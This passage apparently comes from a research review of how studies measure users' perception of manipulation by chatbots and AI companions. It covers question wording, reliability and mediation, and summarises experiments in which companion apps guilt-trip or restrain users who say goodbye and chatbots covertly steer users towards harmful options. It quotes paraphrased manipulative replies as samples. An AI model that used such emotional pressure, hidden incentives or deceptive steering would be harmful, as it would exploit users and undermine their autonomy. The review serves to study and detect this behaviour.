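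*How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion* (Voorveld and Araujo, 2020) provides some evidence that changing who an item names as the source of influence changes what the item measures. The researchers asked 180 people to imagine that a virtual assistant had recommended a brand of chocolate for a dinner party. Participants then rated twelve worries about using the assistant at home, and the researchers looked for worries that tended to go together. The worry that marketers and advertisers would try to influence them went with worries about hacking and leaked data, while the worry that the assistant would influence their decisions went with worries about dependence and freedom of choice. Participants seem to have treated influence by marketers as a security issue and influence by the assistant as an autonomy issue.

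A researcher could avoid some of the ambiguity by naming the company, but users may not remember the name. *The robotic mentalist*, an experiment with a robot that recommended products, told participants that the robot belonged either to a student research project or to a company that recommended only its own products. Only 146 of 200 participants remembered whose robot it was at the end of the questionnaire.

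*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* measured how manipulative participants found both their conversation partner and a campaign. Participants discussed a policy with a chatbot, and the researchers described the conversation as outreach from the campaign. On average, participants rated their agreement at 2.80 out of 7 that the conversation partner had tried to manipulate them, and at 3.19 that the campaign's approach "feels manipulative". The campaign may have seemed more to blame, but it is also easier to agree that an approach feels manipulative than that somebody tried to manipulate you.

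### Attributing intent to software

"Tried to" implies an intention, so users who doubt that software can have one may give a low score even if they strongly object to the messages. This may be rare. Voorveld and Araujo argue that people are likely to treat a virtual assistant as an independent source with intentions, even if they know that it didn't create the information. People also seem to tolerate odd wording. Taken literally, the item about goals in *Beyond Standard Defaults* implies that a set of purchase options has goals. Judging by the scale's high alpha, participants still answered it much as they answered the other three items, perhaps because they took the goals to be the seller's.

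Researchers could check whether the wording of the questions affects manipulation ratings by separately measuring whether people believe the chatbot has intentions. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) used a seven-item scale of how humanlike an agent seems, which includes the item "The agent has intentions". If people who reject that statement give low manipulation ratings even to a blatantly manipulative chatbot, the wording is probably part of the reason.

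Words such as "lie" have a similar problem, because most people distinguish a lie from a mistake by what the speaker knew. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) includes "The system lies to the user" under manipulation in its questionnaire for describing the personality of conversational agents. A user who caught the chatbot in Dana's conversation inventing a Sunday deadline might blame a faulty model and disagree with that statement.

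Wording that doesn't mention the chatbot's intentions has drawbacks too. "The company designed the chatbot to manipulate me" attributes the intent to people, but users must guess at the motives of a firm they have never dealt with, and the item excludes manipulation that nobody planned. "The chatbot's messages were manipulative" doesn't require that guess, but it measures only a judgement of the text, not perceived manipulative intent in Campbell's sense.

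### One message or a whole conversation

Participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* thought back over a conversation of two to six rounds, and those in *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave an overall rating after five to ten rounds. Both groups had to weigh any manipulative message against the rest of the conversation, and the rating doesn't show how they did so. One guilt trip among nine useful answers might barely affect one person's score, while another person might remember only the guilt trip.

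De Freitas and colleagues used a much smaller unit, a single reply, in the experiment that measured perceived manipulation. Participants imagined using an app from an invented company called Companiona and read its reply to a user who had written "I'm going to head off now." This design makes clear which message they were judging, but they had no relationship with the companion and weren't trying to leave. The same reply might seem sweet, or more sinister, after a month of daily conversations.

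Geuens and De Pelsmacker (2017) say in *Planning and conducting experimental advertising research and questionnaire design* that written scenarios can be a valid alternative when realistic material would be too complex to create, but warn that they are still not realistic. Chatbot scenarios also change the respondent's position, because someone who reads one reply in a questionnaire is in some ways like an outside coder, even though the question is about the reader's own perception.

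### The word "manipulate"

"Manipulate" is an accusation, and people are less willing to agree with it than with "influence". In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the statement that the partner was trying to influence the participant's opinion averaged 4.87, about two points more than the statement about manipulation, and a statement about feeling deceived averaged only 1.85. The same people rated the same conversations on all three statements. About a third of them had read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, so the averages would be somewhat different for people who had not.

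The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants could reasonably have noticed the persuasion and found it fair. A researcher could make suspicion of the chatbot seem widespread by reporting only the item about influence, or almost absent by reporting only the item about deception.

Leaving out the word "manipulated" has advantages, because it means different things to different people and may suggest a suspicion that users didn't have during the conversation. But the items that replace it may measure something else. *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence* (2020), a study of chatbots for finance, put "I am suspicious of this chatbot" and "This chatbot appears deceptive" in a five-item trust scale with an alpha of .887. A low score could mean that people thought the chatbot was deceptive, or only that they wouldn't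 trust it with money.

### The questions in use

The table collects questions that researchers have asked about chatbots and virtual assistants. Alpha is blank where researchers used a single question.

| Study | What people judged | Content of the question or scale | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Conversation partner | Tried to manipulate me | 1 | – |
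| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Conversation partner | Persuasion knowledge: tried to influence me, I knew it was persuading me, I could tell how | 3 | .86 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Conversational partner | How manipulative it was, defined by a hidden incentive | 1 | – |
| De Freitas and colleagues | A companion's reply to a goodbye | Emotional manipulation | 2 | Above .83 |
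| Voorveld and Araujo | A virtual assistant's recommendation | Persuasion knowledge, including whether it felt like an advertisement and whether the brand had paid | 4 | .88 |
| *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence* | A finance chatbot | Trust, including suspicion and deceptiveness | 5 | .887 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | AI chatbot | Gave a balanced and objective perspective | 1 | – |
| Akbulut and colleagues | AI chatbot | Put helping me decide first | 1 | – |

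Voorveld and Araujo took their persuasion knowledge scale from earlier research. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites established questionnaires for its items on personality and moral values, but no source for its question about manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues likewise cite sources for their scales on AI literacy and attitudes to AI, but not for their questions about the conversation. These unsourced questions were probably written for the two studies. Neither study used Campbell's six items, nor did *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

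"Persuasion knowledge" also has different roles in these studies. Voorveld and Araujo treat it as a reaction to a recommendation. Brinson, Holiday and George (2024), in *Response to Advertising Delivered by Voice Assistants*, treat it as a step between an advertisement and the response to it. Fröbel (2026), in *Perceived Manipulation by Dark Agents*, treats it as a user trait that affects how strongly users react to perceived manipulation. The first two roles call for a state measure and the third for a trait measure.

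A high alpha doesn't validate any of these questions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) shows how much more work a new scale can involve. Its developers wanted to measure sycophancy in chatbots, which roughly means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. They ran three studies with 291, 291 and 295 participants, aiming for about 300 in each because that is a good sample size for finding out which items belong together. In the first study, each participant read one of sixteen excerpts from conversations with chatbots that had different instructions about empathy. Even this scale might need another check before people use it to rate their own conversations, because participants in that study read someone else's.

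### Combined judgements

Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* rated from 1 to 7 "how manipulative" their partner was, which was explained in the question as having "a hidden incentive they were trying to push you towards". Participants therefore had to judge their partner's behaviour and also guess whether it had a secret goal.

A user's rating can depend on whether she follows the given definition of manipulation or her own understanding of the word. Suppose Dana thinks the chatbot has secret instructions to encourage people to save money, and approves. The definition calls for a high rating, but she might give a low one because she doesn't consider the chatbot manipulative. If a chatbot openly said it worked for a car dealer and then made her feel guilty, she might want to give it a 7 even though it had hidden nothing.

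This matters in *The Hidden Puppet Master* because some of its agents had hidden incentives meant to benefit the user. The trained annotators who checked a sample of 17 conversations scored manipulation and the pursuit of a hidden incentive separately. They agreed more about the incentive (Krippendorff's alpha of .80) than about manipulation (.61). The sample is small, but it suggests that people can agree about a chatbot's aim and still disagree about how manipulative it was.

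The definition does help, because it gives users something specific to look for and researchers know whether the incentive was there. Other questions in the study can help to interpret the rating. Participants rated whether their partner had good intentions, and whether it was pushing them towards a decision that would harm or benefit them. A user who gave high ratings for both manipulation and benefit probably suspected a hidden but benign goal. After learning what the incentive was, participants also rated how morally wrong it was, so the study measured detecting the incentive separately from objecting to it.

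However, the study's account of manipulation is broader than its question, because it includes exploiting a person's weaknesses and tailoring influence to the individual. Participants rated whether the replies felt personalised, but not whether the agent had exploited a weakness. A user who felt that the agent had exploited her loneliness could report this in an open answer, but only if she thought of it herself.

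De Freitas and colleagues' two items specify *emotional* manipulation, which suits a companion that begs people to stay, but they might miss a false statistic or a biased product comparison. The researchers also measured how polite and how positive the reply seemed, with two items for each. This is useful because people might call a reply manipulative when they mainly find it rude. The researchers could then check how strongly perceived manipulation predicted a wish to stop using the app after controlling for politeness and tone.

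Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate on a five-point scale whether the chatbot "provided me with a balanced and objective perspective" and whether its "main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself". They did not ask about manipulation. Their wording avoids implying that the chatbot did something wrong, but neither question can replace one about manipulation. A chatbot that openly argues for one side is unbalanced without being manipulative, and one that frightens a smoker into quitting could be manipulative even if its main priority is the smoker's interests. The second question also assumes that a chatbot has priorities, so it raises the same difficulty about intent as "tried to".

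### Limits of a single question

A single question can work well for comparing large groups because random errors tend to average out. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compared people who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI with people who saw no label. With about 500 people in each group, it could rule out a difference of more than 0.4 points in perceived manipulation.

It works less well for finding out whether individual users' ratings match something else, such as transcript codes. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

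observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of codes).

Suppose the true correlation between users' ratings and coders' ratings is .80, and the coders' ratings have a reliability of .61, like the annotators' manipulation scores in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. A single question about as reliable as one item from Campbell's scale in Jansen's thesis (roughly .55) would give an observed correlation of about .46. All six items, with a reliability of .88, would give about .59. A researcher who used the single question might conclude that users and coders judged the chatbots quite differently, when much of the disagreement was random error.

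Researchers who ask a single question also can't tell from the answers whether it covers only part of a concept. De Freitas and colleagues had planned to measure perceived legal liability with two items, one on whether the company was liable and one on whether it deserved to be sued. The items' alpha was only .28, which implies a correlation of about .16, so the researchers analysed them separately. If they had asked only one, they would have had no sign that answers to the other would differ. Users could likewise give different weight to unfairness, pressure and concealment when they judge whether a chatbot is "manipulative".

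### Comparing chatbots with people and advertisements

A researcher might want to know whether users find a chatbot more manipulative than a salesperson or a commercial. Giving people the same questions about each isn't enough, because the questions may not work in the same way. Psychologists call the property they need measurement invariance. For each item, they assume roughly that

answer = *a* + *b* × perceived manipulative intent + random error,

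where *a* is the item's starting level and *b* is how strongly the answer responds to what the person perceives. The items first have to belong together in the same way for every kind of persuader. Comparing how strongly perceived manipulation relates to something else, such as trust, then requires *b* to be the same for each. To compare averages, *a* has to be the same too.

Doubts about machine intent could violate both conditions. Suppose people rate a salesperson *x* for trying to manipulate them. When a chatbot uses the same words, 30% of people mark 1 because they think software can't try to do anything, and the rest still answer *x*. The chatbot's average is 0.7*x* + 0.3. Behaviour rated 5 in the salesperson averages 3.8 in the chatbot, and behaviour rated 2 averages 1.7. The chatbot seems less manipulative than a person who behaved identically, and the gap between its better and worse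 behaviour shrinks from 3 points to 2.1.

Comparisons between two chatbots have the same weakness if one seems more human. If a friendly name reduced the share of doubters from 30% to 20%, the average for the worse behaviour would rise from 3.8 to 4.2 although nobody found it any more improper. Names do affect answers to related questions. In Voorveld and Araujo's experiment, people were less worried about their autonomy when the assistant was called Charlie (3.48 out of 7) than when it had no name (4.02). Their awareness of persuasion was slightly higher with the name (5.47 compared with 5.19), but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. The experiment can't show whether the name changed how people saw the assistant or how they understood the questions.

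Researchers disagree about how serious such changes are. *Beyond Standard Defaults* calls its change from advertisements to purchase options "minor wording modifications". *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* adapted a 20-item scale of support from people online to refer to AI chat tools, and warns that the result is not fully equivalent to the original. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also drew on research on people, basing its questions about trust in AI assistants on a model of trust in organisations that covers ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence may mean something different when the trusted party is a program.

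No study in the table could test whether its questions work equally well for chatbots, people and advertisements, because each study's participants judged only one of these. Voorveld and Araujo compared spoken and written recommendations, but had only about 30 people for each combination of device and name, far too few to test convincingly whether the questions work equally well for both.

A proper test could show everyone the same message and randomly attribute it to a chatbot, a salesperson or an advertisement. It would need several items and probably at least 300 people for each source. Because an advertisement can't reply, all three groups would have to judge a single message, so the test wouldn't show whether the items still worked the same way after a long conversation with a chatbot or a salesperson.

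## Do the ratings rise when a chatbot manipulates more openly?

A useful question about manipulation should produce higher ratings for a chatbot that begs people to stay than for one that simply says goodbye. Researchers can test this by writing several replies, some more openly manipulative than others, and giving each one to a different group. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with AI companions, apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They collected manipulative messages from real apps, sent some to people in live chats, and asked other people how manipulative the messages seemed.

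### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Most of the companies behind these apps earn more when people stay longer, and a goodbye is a clear sign that a user wants to leave. The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. They call these real farewells in the paper's abstract, but a language model played the user. It made small talk for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a prewritten line such as "It's time for me to head out" and recorded the reply.

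Two of the researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish, a wellness app. The headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the share is 31% of 1,200 replies. The two researchers agreed closely on every app (alpha of .91 or higher), but they had devised the categories themselves after reading the replies, which makes agreement easier.

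The table shows the five tactics the researchers later tested. Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, and in 3% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot ignored the goodbye.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Reply in the experiments, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | 34% | Going already, when we've only just started getting acquainted? |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | You're all I exist for, so please stay |
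| Pressure to respond | 20% | You're leaving without even giving me an answer? |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | All right, but there's something else I want to tell you first |
| Coercive restraint | 13% | The chatbot grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go |

### Effects on live conversations

In the first live experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of the five manipulative replies or with a friendly farewell. Participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but didn't tell them in advance.

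All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the friendly farewell did. Participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after the friendly farewell, compared with 98 seconds and 3.60 messages after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Cohen's *d* expresses such a gap as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. For the number of messages, *d* was 1.31 with the fear-of-missing-out reply and between 0.43 and 0.67 with the other four.

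Neither enjoyment nor guilt statistically explained the extra engagement, but curiosity did for the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer. Some apparently wrote short, irritated answers before leaving.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. When a chatbot pleaded not to be abandoned, one person told it to take care of itself. Others called Jessie a weirdo or asked whether it was threatening them.

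Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral farewell after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. Conversation length made no detectable difference. The manipulative reply kept people talking and raised their curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but left their enjoyment unchanged.

### Ratings of the same messages

In the final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, which used the invented Companiona app, 1,137 new participants each read a single reply to a goodbye. The researchers kept the same five manipulative replies but replaced the friendly farewell with a flatter one, "Okay. That's all for now," so that its warmth would not exaggerate the contrast. Participants rated how emotionally manipulative, polite and positive the reply was, and said what they would do about it.

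All five replies scored higher for manipulation than the neutral farewell, each with a *p*-value below .001. With about 190 people in each group, this means each difference was at least roughly a third of a standard deviation, so none was tiny. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, but five results this clear are unlikely to be due to chance.

People's intentions varied much more. The table compares the live experiment with this one. "Pushback" is the share of participants who reacted negatively to Jessie, among those whose conversations the researchers read.

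| Reply | Live chat: seconds stayed | Live chat: pushback | Readers: intention to quit (0–100) | Readers: intention to complain or warn others (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly farewell | 15.9 | – | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 4.1% | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 6.4% | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 10.9% | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 20.8% | 70.0 | 62.1 |
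| Coercive restraint | 63.3 | 32.6% | 73.8 | 67.3 |

Coercive restraint had large effects on intentions to quit (*d* = 0.96) and to complain (*d* = 1.21), and emotional neglect had slightly smaller ones (0.80 and 1.00). Both replies also made people think the company was more liable and more deserving of a lawsuit. Pressure to respond had moderate effects on both intentions (0.49 and 0.65) but not on the legal questions.

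The fear-of-missing-out reply raised none of these outcomes significantly, although it was the best at keeping people in the chat. Its effect on complaints was 0.1 points out of 100. The paper's discussion puts the premature-exit reply in the same category, but the premature-exit reply did raise perceived liability, from 58.0 to 65.8 (*d* = 0.23, *p* = .029). With twenty comparisons between tactics and the neutral farewell, one result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

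A company that tracked complaints and cancellations would therefore probably learn to stop its chatbot from pretending to grab users by the arm, but it would have little reason to drop the tactic that kept them chatting longest. Asking users how manipulated they felt would at least have distinguished that tactic from a neutral farewell.

De Freitas later said in an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation by fear of missing out. This seems to conflict with the experiment, where readers rated that reply as more manipulative than a neutral one. Both could be true, because a group's average can rise when a minority finds the reply very manipulative and most people see little wrong with it. It is also easier to find a reply manipulative when a questionnaire asks about it than to notice the manipulation during a chat,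 when the reply has made you curious.

### Readers and users

The raters had read only two lines of an imagined chat, so they were more like lay coders labeling a transcript than like users. The result is therefore better evidence of how manipulative a chatbot seems to outside readers than of how manipulated its users feel.

The result is good evidence for the researchers' own codes. Two researchers had classified these kinds of replies as manipulative, and hundreds of participants agreed, on average, that they were more manipulative than a neutral farewell. The result is weaker evidence about whether users notice manipulation. The reply was almost the only thing on the page, and the researchers excluded people who failed either of two comprehension questions, one of which asked them to identify the reply. In a real conversation, some users would skim past the reply and give low ratings.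 Those ratings would accurately report what they perceived, so a study of users would have to keep them.

In the table, the five tactics rank in the same order by pushback in the live chats as by readers' intentions to quit and to complain. People may therefore object similarly to an arm-grabbing chatbot whether they read about it or chat with it. But this comparison rests on one message per tactic, and the researchers looked for pushback only among participants who had written back, so the figures would leave out anyone who was disgusted and left immediately.

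The simplest way to find out would have been to ask the live participants, which would have taken two questions and a few seconds. The researchers asked them about anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment after the chat but not about manipulation, so the 2025 working paper has no manipulation ratings from anyone who was actually trying to leave.

According to a summary of an April 2026 talk on the work of De Freitas and colleagues, perceiving manipulative intent weakens the engagement that comes from curiosity. The summary gives no figures. If this is right, users who notice the manipulation are less likely to respond to it, much as Cotte, Coulter and Moore found with guilt appeals. The users who stayed longest would then tend to report the least manipulation.

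### Tactics that pass for good manners

Flattery and friendliness are harder than threats to recognise as manipulative tactics, because people expect chatbots to be nice. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven pairs of chatbot replies. One reply in each pair used a manipulative tactic and the other answered the same request without it. The interviewers did not tell participants this, and asked them whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

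Thirty-one of the 34 participants objected when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting with a list of products to buy. Twenty-nine objected to one that posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed an answer padded to prolong the interaction. One participant with little knowledge of AI said she would have believed a chatbot that placed her in the top 1–2% for intelligence.

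These are counts from interviews rather than scores on a scale, and the paper's totals aren't entirely consistent. It reports in one place that participants recognised 83% of the tactics, and in another that they recognised 7.5 out of 11, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who recognised a tactic only after the interviewer had defined it. The differences between tactics are large enough that this discrepancy hardly matters. A chatbot that manipulates users by selling them things would probably get worse ratings than one that manipulates them with compliments, even if the compliments did more harm.

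Seeing both replies also made the task easier. One participant found it heart-warming when a chatbot praised someone for giving up their medication, and felt deceived only after reading the more cautious reply. Users normally see only one reply, so even these recognition rates may be higher than in everyday use.

Recognising a tactic did not always make people dislike it. Shi and colleagues found that participants preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where they recognised the manipulation. About a third of those who recognised the flattery preferred it, but only one of the 31 who recognised the product promotion did. One participant described the flattery as manipulation, "just not in a bad way." That person's chatbot would score fairly low on a scale like Campbell's, which mostly measures how much users object.

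### Lies, omissions and rambling

The farewell messages all work through emotion, whereas Fröbel tested manipulation in which an AI agent breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. Fröbel applied Information Manipulation Theory, which holds that people often mislead others by covertly violating the expectations that a speaker will be truthful, give enough information, stay relevant and be clear.

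The chatbot that advised Dana about her car broke one of the four rules by being untruthful about the Sunday deadline. It could have broken the other three by leaving out what the repair would cost, changing the subject when she mentioned the inspection, or obscuring the price of a new car with jargon. In Fröbel's study, all four kinds of violation raised perceived manipulation. People who felt more manipulated also had a weaker parasocial preference, meaning they were less inclined to favour the agent in the one-sided way that viewers become attached to a television presenter. The reaction was stronger among people with low persuasion knowledge.

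People also gave higher ratings to an agent that misinformed them, which extends the evidence beyond pleading and guilt. But a language model can also be unclear or irrelevant because it works poorly. If rambling alone raises perceived manipulation, a clumsy but honest chatbot could score higher than a fluent, deceptive one. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants reasoned similarly, objecting to the padded answer because it wasted their time.

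### Manipulative or merely unpleasant?

A high rating could also mean that people found a message rude or gloomy. The chatbot that forbids someone to leave is hostile as well as manipulative, so readers might rate it badly on any question that let them express disapproval.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) show how much a chatbot's tone can affect people's opinions of it. In their study, 360 people talked for three minutes with a chatbot collecting money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational arguments. The researchers asked participants about trust, risk, benevolence and competence, but not about manipulation.

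All eight versions had instructions to make up realistic data or stories, so none was designed to be more honest than the others. Participants still trusted the pessimistic versions 0.22 points less and rated them 0.37 points less competent. Using emotional rather than rational arguments had no detectable effect on ratings of trust or benevolence, even though the emotional versions had instructions to appeal to people's feelings with personal stories. A researcher who took low trust as a sign of perceived manipulation would have concluded that the pessimistic versions were the manipulative ones.

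People may mistake a gloomy tone for an emotional appeal. In a separate check with 193 participants, 89% correctly identified whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, and 74% correctly identified whether its arguments were emotional or rational. But for the two pessimistic versions with rational arguments, only 38% and 49% recognised the arguments as rational. A codebook that counts emotional appeals as manipulative cues would separate these versions from the emotional ones, but many users apparently couldn't tell them apart.

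Participants donated slightly more when the chatbot was pessimistic, but the difference was borderline significant (*p* = .05), and donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions as a whole.

De Freitas and colleagues used mediation models to compare how well ratings of manipulation, politeness and positivity accounted for each tactic's effect on people's intentions. Only perceived manipulation consistently accounted for the effect on whether people thought the company deserved to be sued. For legal liability, politeness also accounted for some of the effect of most tactics, but perceived manipulation was at least twice as strong.

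Tone mattered more for quitting and complaining. Perceived manipulation was at least twice as strong as either of the other ratings for fear of missing out, premature exit and emotional neglect. For coercive restraint and pressure to respond, how negative the reply seemed mattered about as much as how manipulative it seemed. The three ratings were not interchangeable, so people evidently didn't use the manipulation question just to report rudeness.

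These models don't show why a reply got a high manipulation rating, though. They separately estimate how much a tactic changed perceived manipulation, politeness and positivity, and then how each rating relates to people's intentions. Coercive restraint could have scored high for manipulation partly because it was rude, and the models' results would be much the same.

The mildest tactic is better evidence on this point. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is civil, and the neutral farewell was rather curt, yet readers rated the civil sentence as more manipulative. They can't have been rating only unpleasantness, though tone could still account for much of the score of a chatbot that grabs and pleads.

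### Why mediation does not establish cause

The paper's mediation models invite a causal story in which a guilt trip makes people feel manipulated, and feeling manipulated makes them complain. In its simplest form, the calculation is

indirect effect = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is how much the tactic raises perceived manipulation, and *b* is how much higher the intention to complain is for each extra point of perceived manipulation among people who saw the same reply. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so *a* is a genuine effect of the tactic. They did not assign perceived manipulation at random. Participants supplied it themselves, moments before or after saying whether they would complain, so *b* is only a correlation.

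Suppose that perceived manipulation has no influence on intention to complain, and that people's ratings of both reflect how much they dislike the reply. A guilt trip increases dislike by 20 points, so both ratings rise by 20. Among people who saw the same reply, if half of the variation in manipulation ratings comes from differences in dislike and the rest is random error, each extra point of perceived manipulation will go with about half a point more intention to complain. A researcher would multiply 20 by 0.5 and wrongly conclude that perceived manipulation caused 10 points of the 20-point rise in intention to complain.

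Controlling for politeness and positivity helps only if these ratings capture all of the dislike. Two questions on each can't measure tone perfectly, and people may dislike a reply for other reasons, such as finding it creepy. Feeling manipulated could also cause the dislike rather than result from it, as in Kirmani and Zhu's camera study. De Freitas and colleagues varied the order of the questions, which prevents one order from biasing all the answers but doesn't show which judgement people formed first.

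The fear-of-missing-out reply raised perceived manipulation but barely changed complaints, even though, in the models, perceived manipulation is a significant mediator of the reply's effect on complaints. Perhaps feeling manipulated did make people want to complain, but something else about the reply, such as its friendliness compared with the curt farewell, cancelled this out. Or perhaps people who are quick to see manipulation are also quick to complain, and making a reply seem slightly more manipulative has no effect on complaints. The models fit both explanations.

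A better test of tone would vary it separately from manipulation. None of the six farewells was rude without also trying to keep the user there. The test could add a reply such as "Good, I was getting tired of you", which insults the user but gives them no reason to stay. If readers rated it as highly for manipulation as the pleading reply, the question would be measuring unpleasantness.

To test whether perceived manipulation causes complaints, researchers could show all participants the same reply but vary what they say about its origin. They could tell half of the participants that the company wrote it to lengthen conversations, and the other half that a volunteer wrote it for a fictional character. Learning that a company designs its goodbyes this way might make people angry at the company without changing how they see the reply, so the researchers would also need to measure opinions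 of the company.

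## Do users notice a hidden aim when nobody tells them?

In studies of chatbots with a hidden incentive, most people don't seem to suspect much after an ordinary conversation. Such a chatbot can look like any other helpful adviser, unlike a companion app that makes its aim fairly plain by begging someone to stay. But only some of the studies included an honest chatbot for comparison, and without one the ratings are hard to interpret.

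### A harmful adviser, with and without warnings

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they picked, such as productivity or trusting companies with personal data. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim without revealing it. Before each reply it chose at most one manipulative tactic, and it backed off if the participant resisted. The researchers made it subtle because an earlier version was often so blatant that people in trial interviews saw through it unaided. How many people notice a hidden aim therefore depends partly on how well the researchers hide it.

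The chat looked ordinary to 250 participants. The other 238 saw a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. In their chats, each reply that used a tactic also carried a tag, which they could open to see the manipulative phrase and the aim it might serve. Everyone sent seven to ten messages and then rated the chatbot and its advice. The researchers then revealed the chatbot's aim and repeated the questions about the advice.

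| Average rating (1–7) | No warning | No warning, after debriefing | Live warnings | Live warnings, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | – | 3.51 | – |
| The chatbot was ethical | 4.59 | – | 2.81 | – |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| The advice was helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
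| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The unwarned participants moved an average of 15.30 points out of 100 towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting, and still tended to agree that it had good intentions. Those who saw the warnings moved an average of 3.30 points. Their average rating for good intentions was only half a point below the midpoint, although the interface had flagged manipulation reply by reply.

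None of these questions is about manipulation, so the answers are only proxies for perceived manipulative intent. Before the debriefing, the researchers did ask all participants what they thought the chatbot had been trying to achieve. The number of unwarned participants who guessed its aim would have been a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report it.

The debriefing raised the unwarned group's rating of bias by about a point, to 5.28, which was still lower than the warned group's rating of 5.55 before any debriefing. People who have already accepted some advice may be reluctant to call it slanted, or may have found parts of it useful despite the chatbot's aim. Ratings from after a debriefing are therefore a poor guide to what users would have said if they had noticed the aim during the chat. The researchers didn't repeat the question about good intentions after the debriefing.

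Users' messages are also a poor guide to what they noticed. The researchers coded all 1,927 messages from the warned group, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives, for instance by asking whether it was trying to manipulate the user. Another 28.4% disputed the content of its advice, and 40.5% showed no resistance. The whole group had seen a notice about manipulation, so someone who never accuses a chatbot may still suspect it. The researchers did not code the unwarned group's messages, so how often those participants challenged the chatbot's motives is unknown.

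### Why a study needs an honest agent

Everyone in this experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the unwarned group's score of 5.02 for good intentions is hard to interpret. Users noticed almost nothing if an honest adviser would have scored 5.1, but quite a lot if it would have scored 6.0, even if few would have accused the chatbot of anything.

The same problem affects yes-or-no questions. If 40% of people who talk to a steering agent report that it manipulated them, but 30% of those who talk to an honest agent report the same, then the 40% is weak evidence that users detect the steering.

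Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". Reports of manipulation by the steering agent are hits, and reports of manipulation by the honest one are false alarms. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate, sensitivity is

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of .50 is at 0, .40 is at −0.25 and .30 is at −0.52, so d′, the difference between the last two, is about 0.27. A person with that sensitivity who talked to one agent of each kind would pick the steering one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

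The formula assumes that each conversation leaves the user with an impression of how manipulative the agent was, and that the user says "yes" if the impression is strong enough. d′ is the average difference between the impressions the two agents leave, measured in standard deviations. Since each user normally meets only one agent, d′ describes the group rather than any individual's skill at telling the agents apart. For ratings from 1 to 7, the equivalent is Cohen's *d* between ratings of the steering agent and ratings of the honest one.

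### Suspicions that nobody asked for

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a neutral agent, which tried to help the user, with two agents that had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option. One of those two also had a list of psychological tactics. The study gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, which participants rated before and after talking to an agent.

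| | Neutral agent | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: decisions that switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: people who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Money: people who mentioned ulterior motives | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: decisions that switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: people who found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
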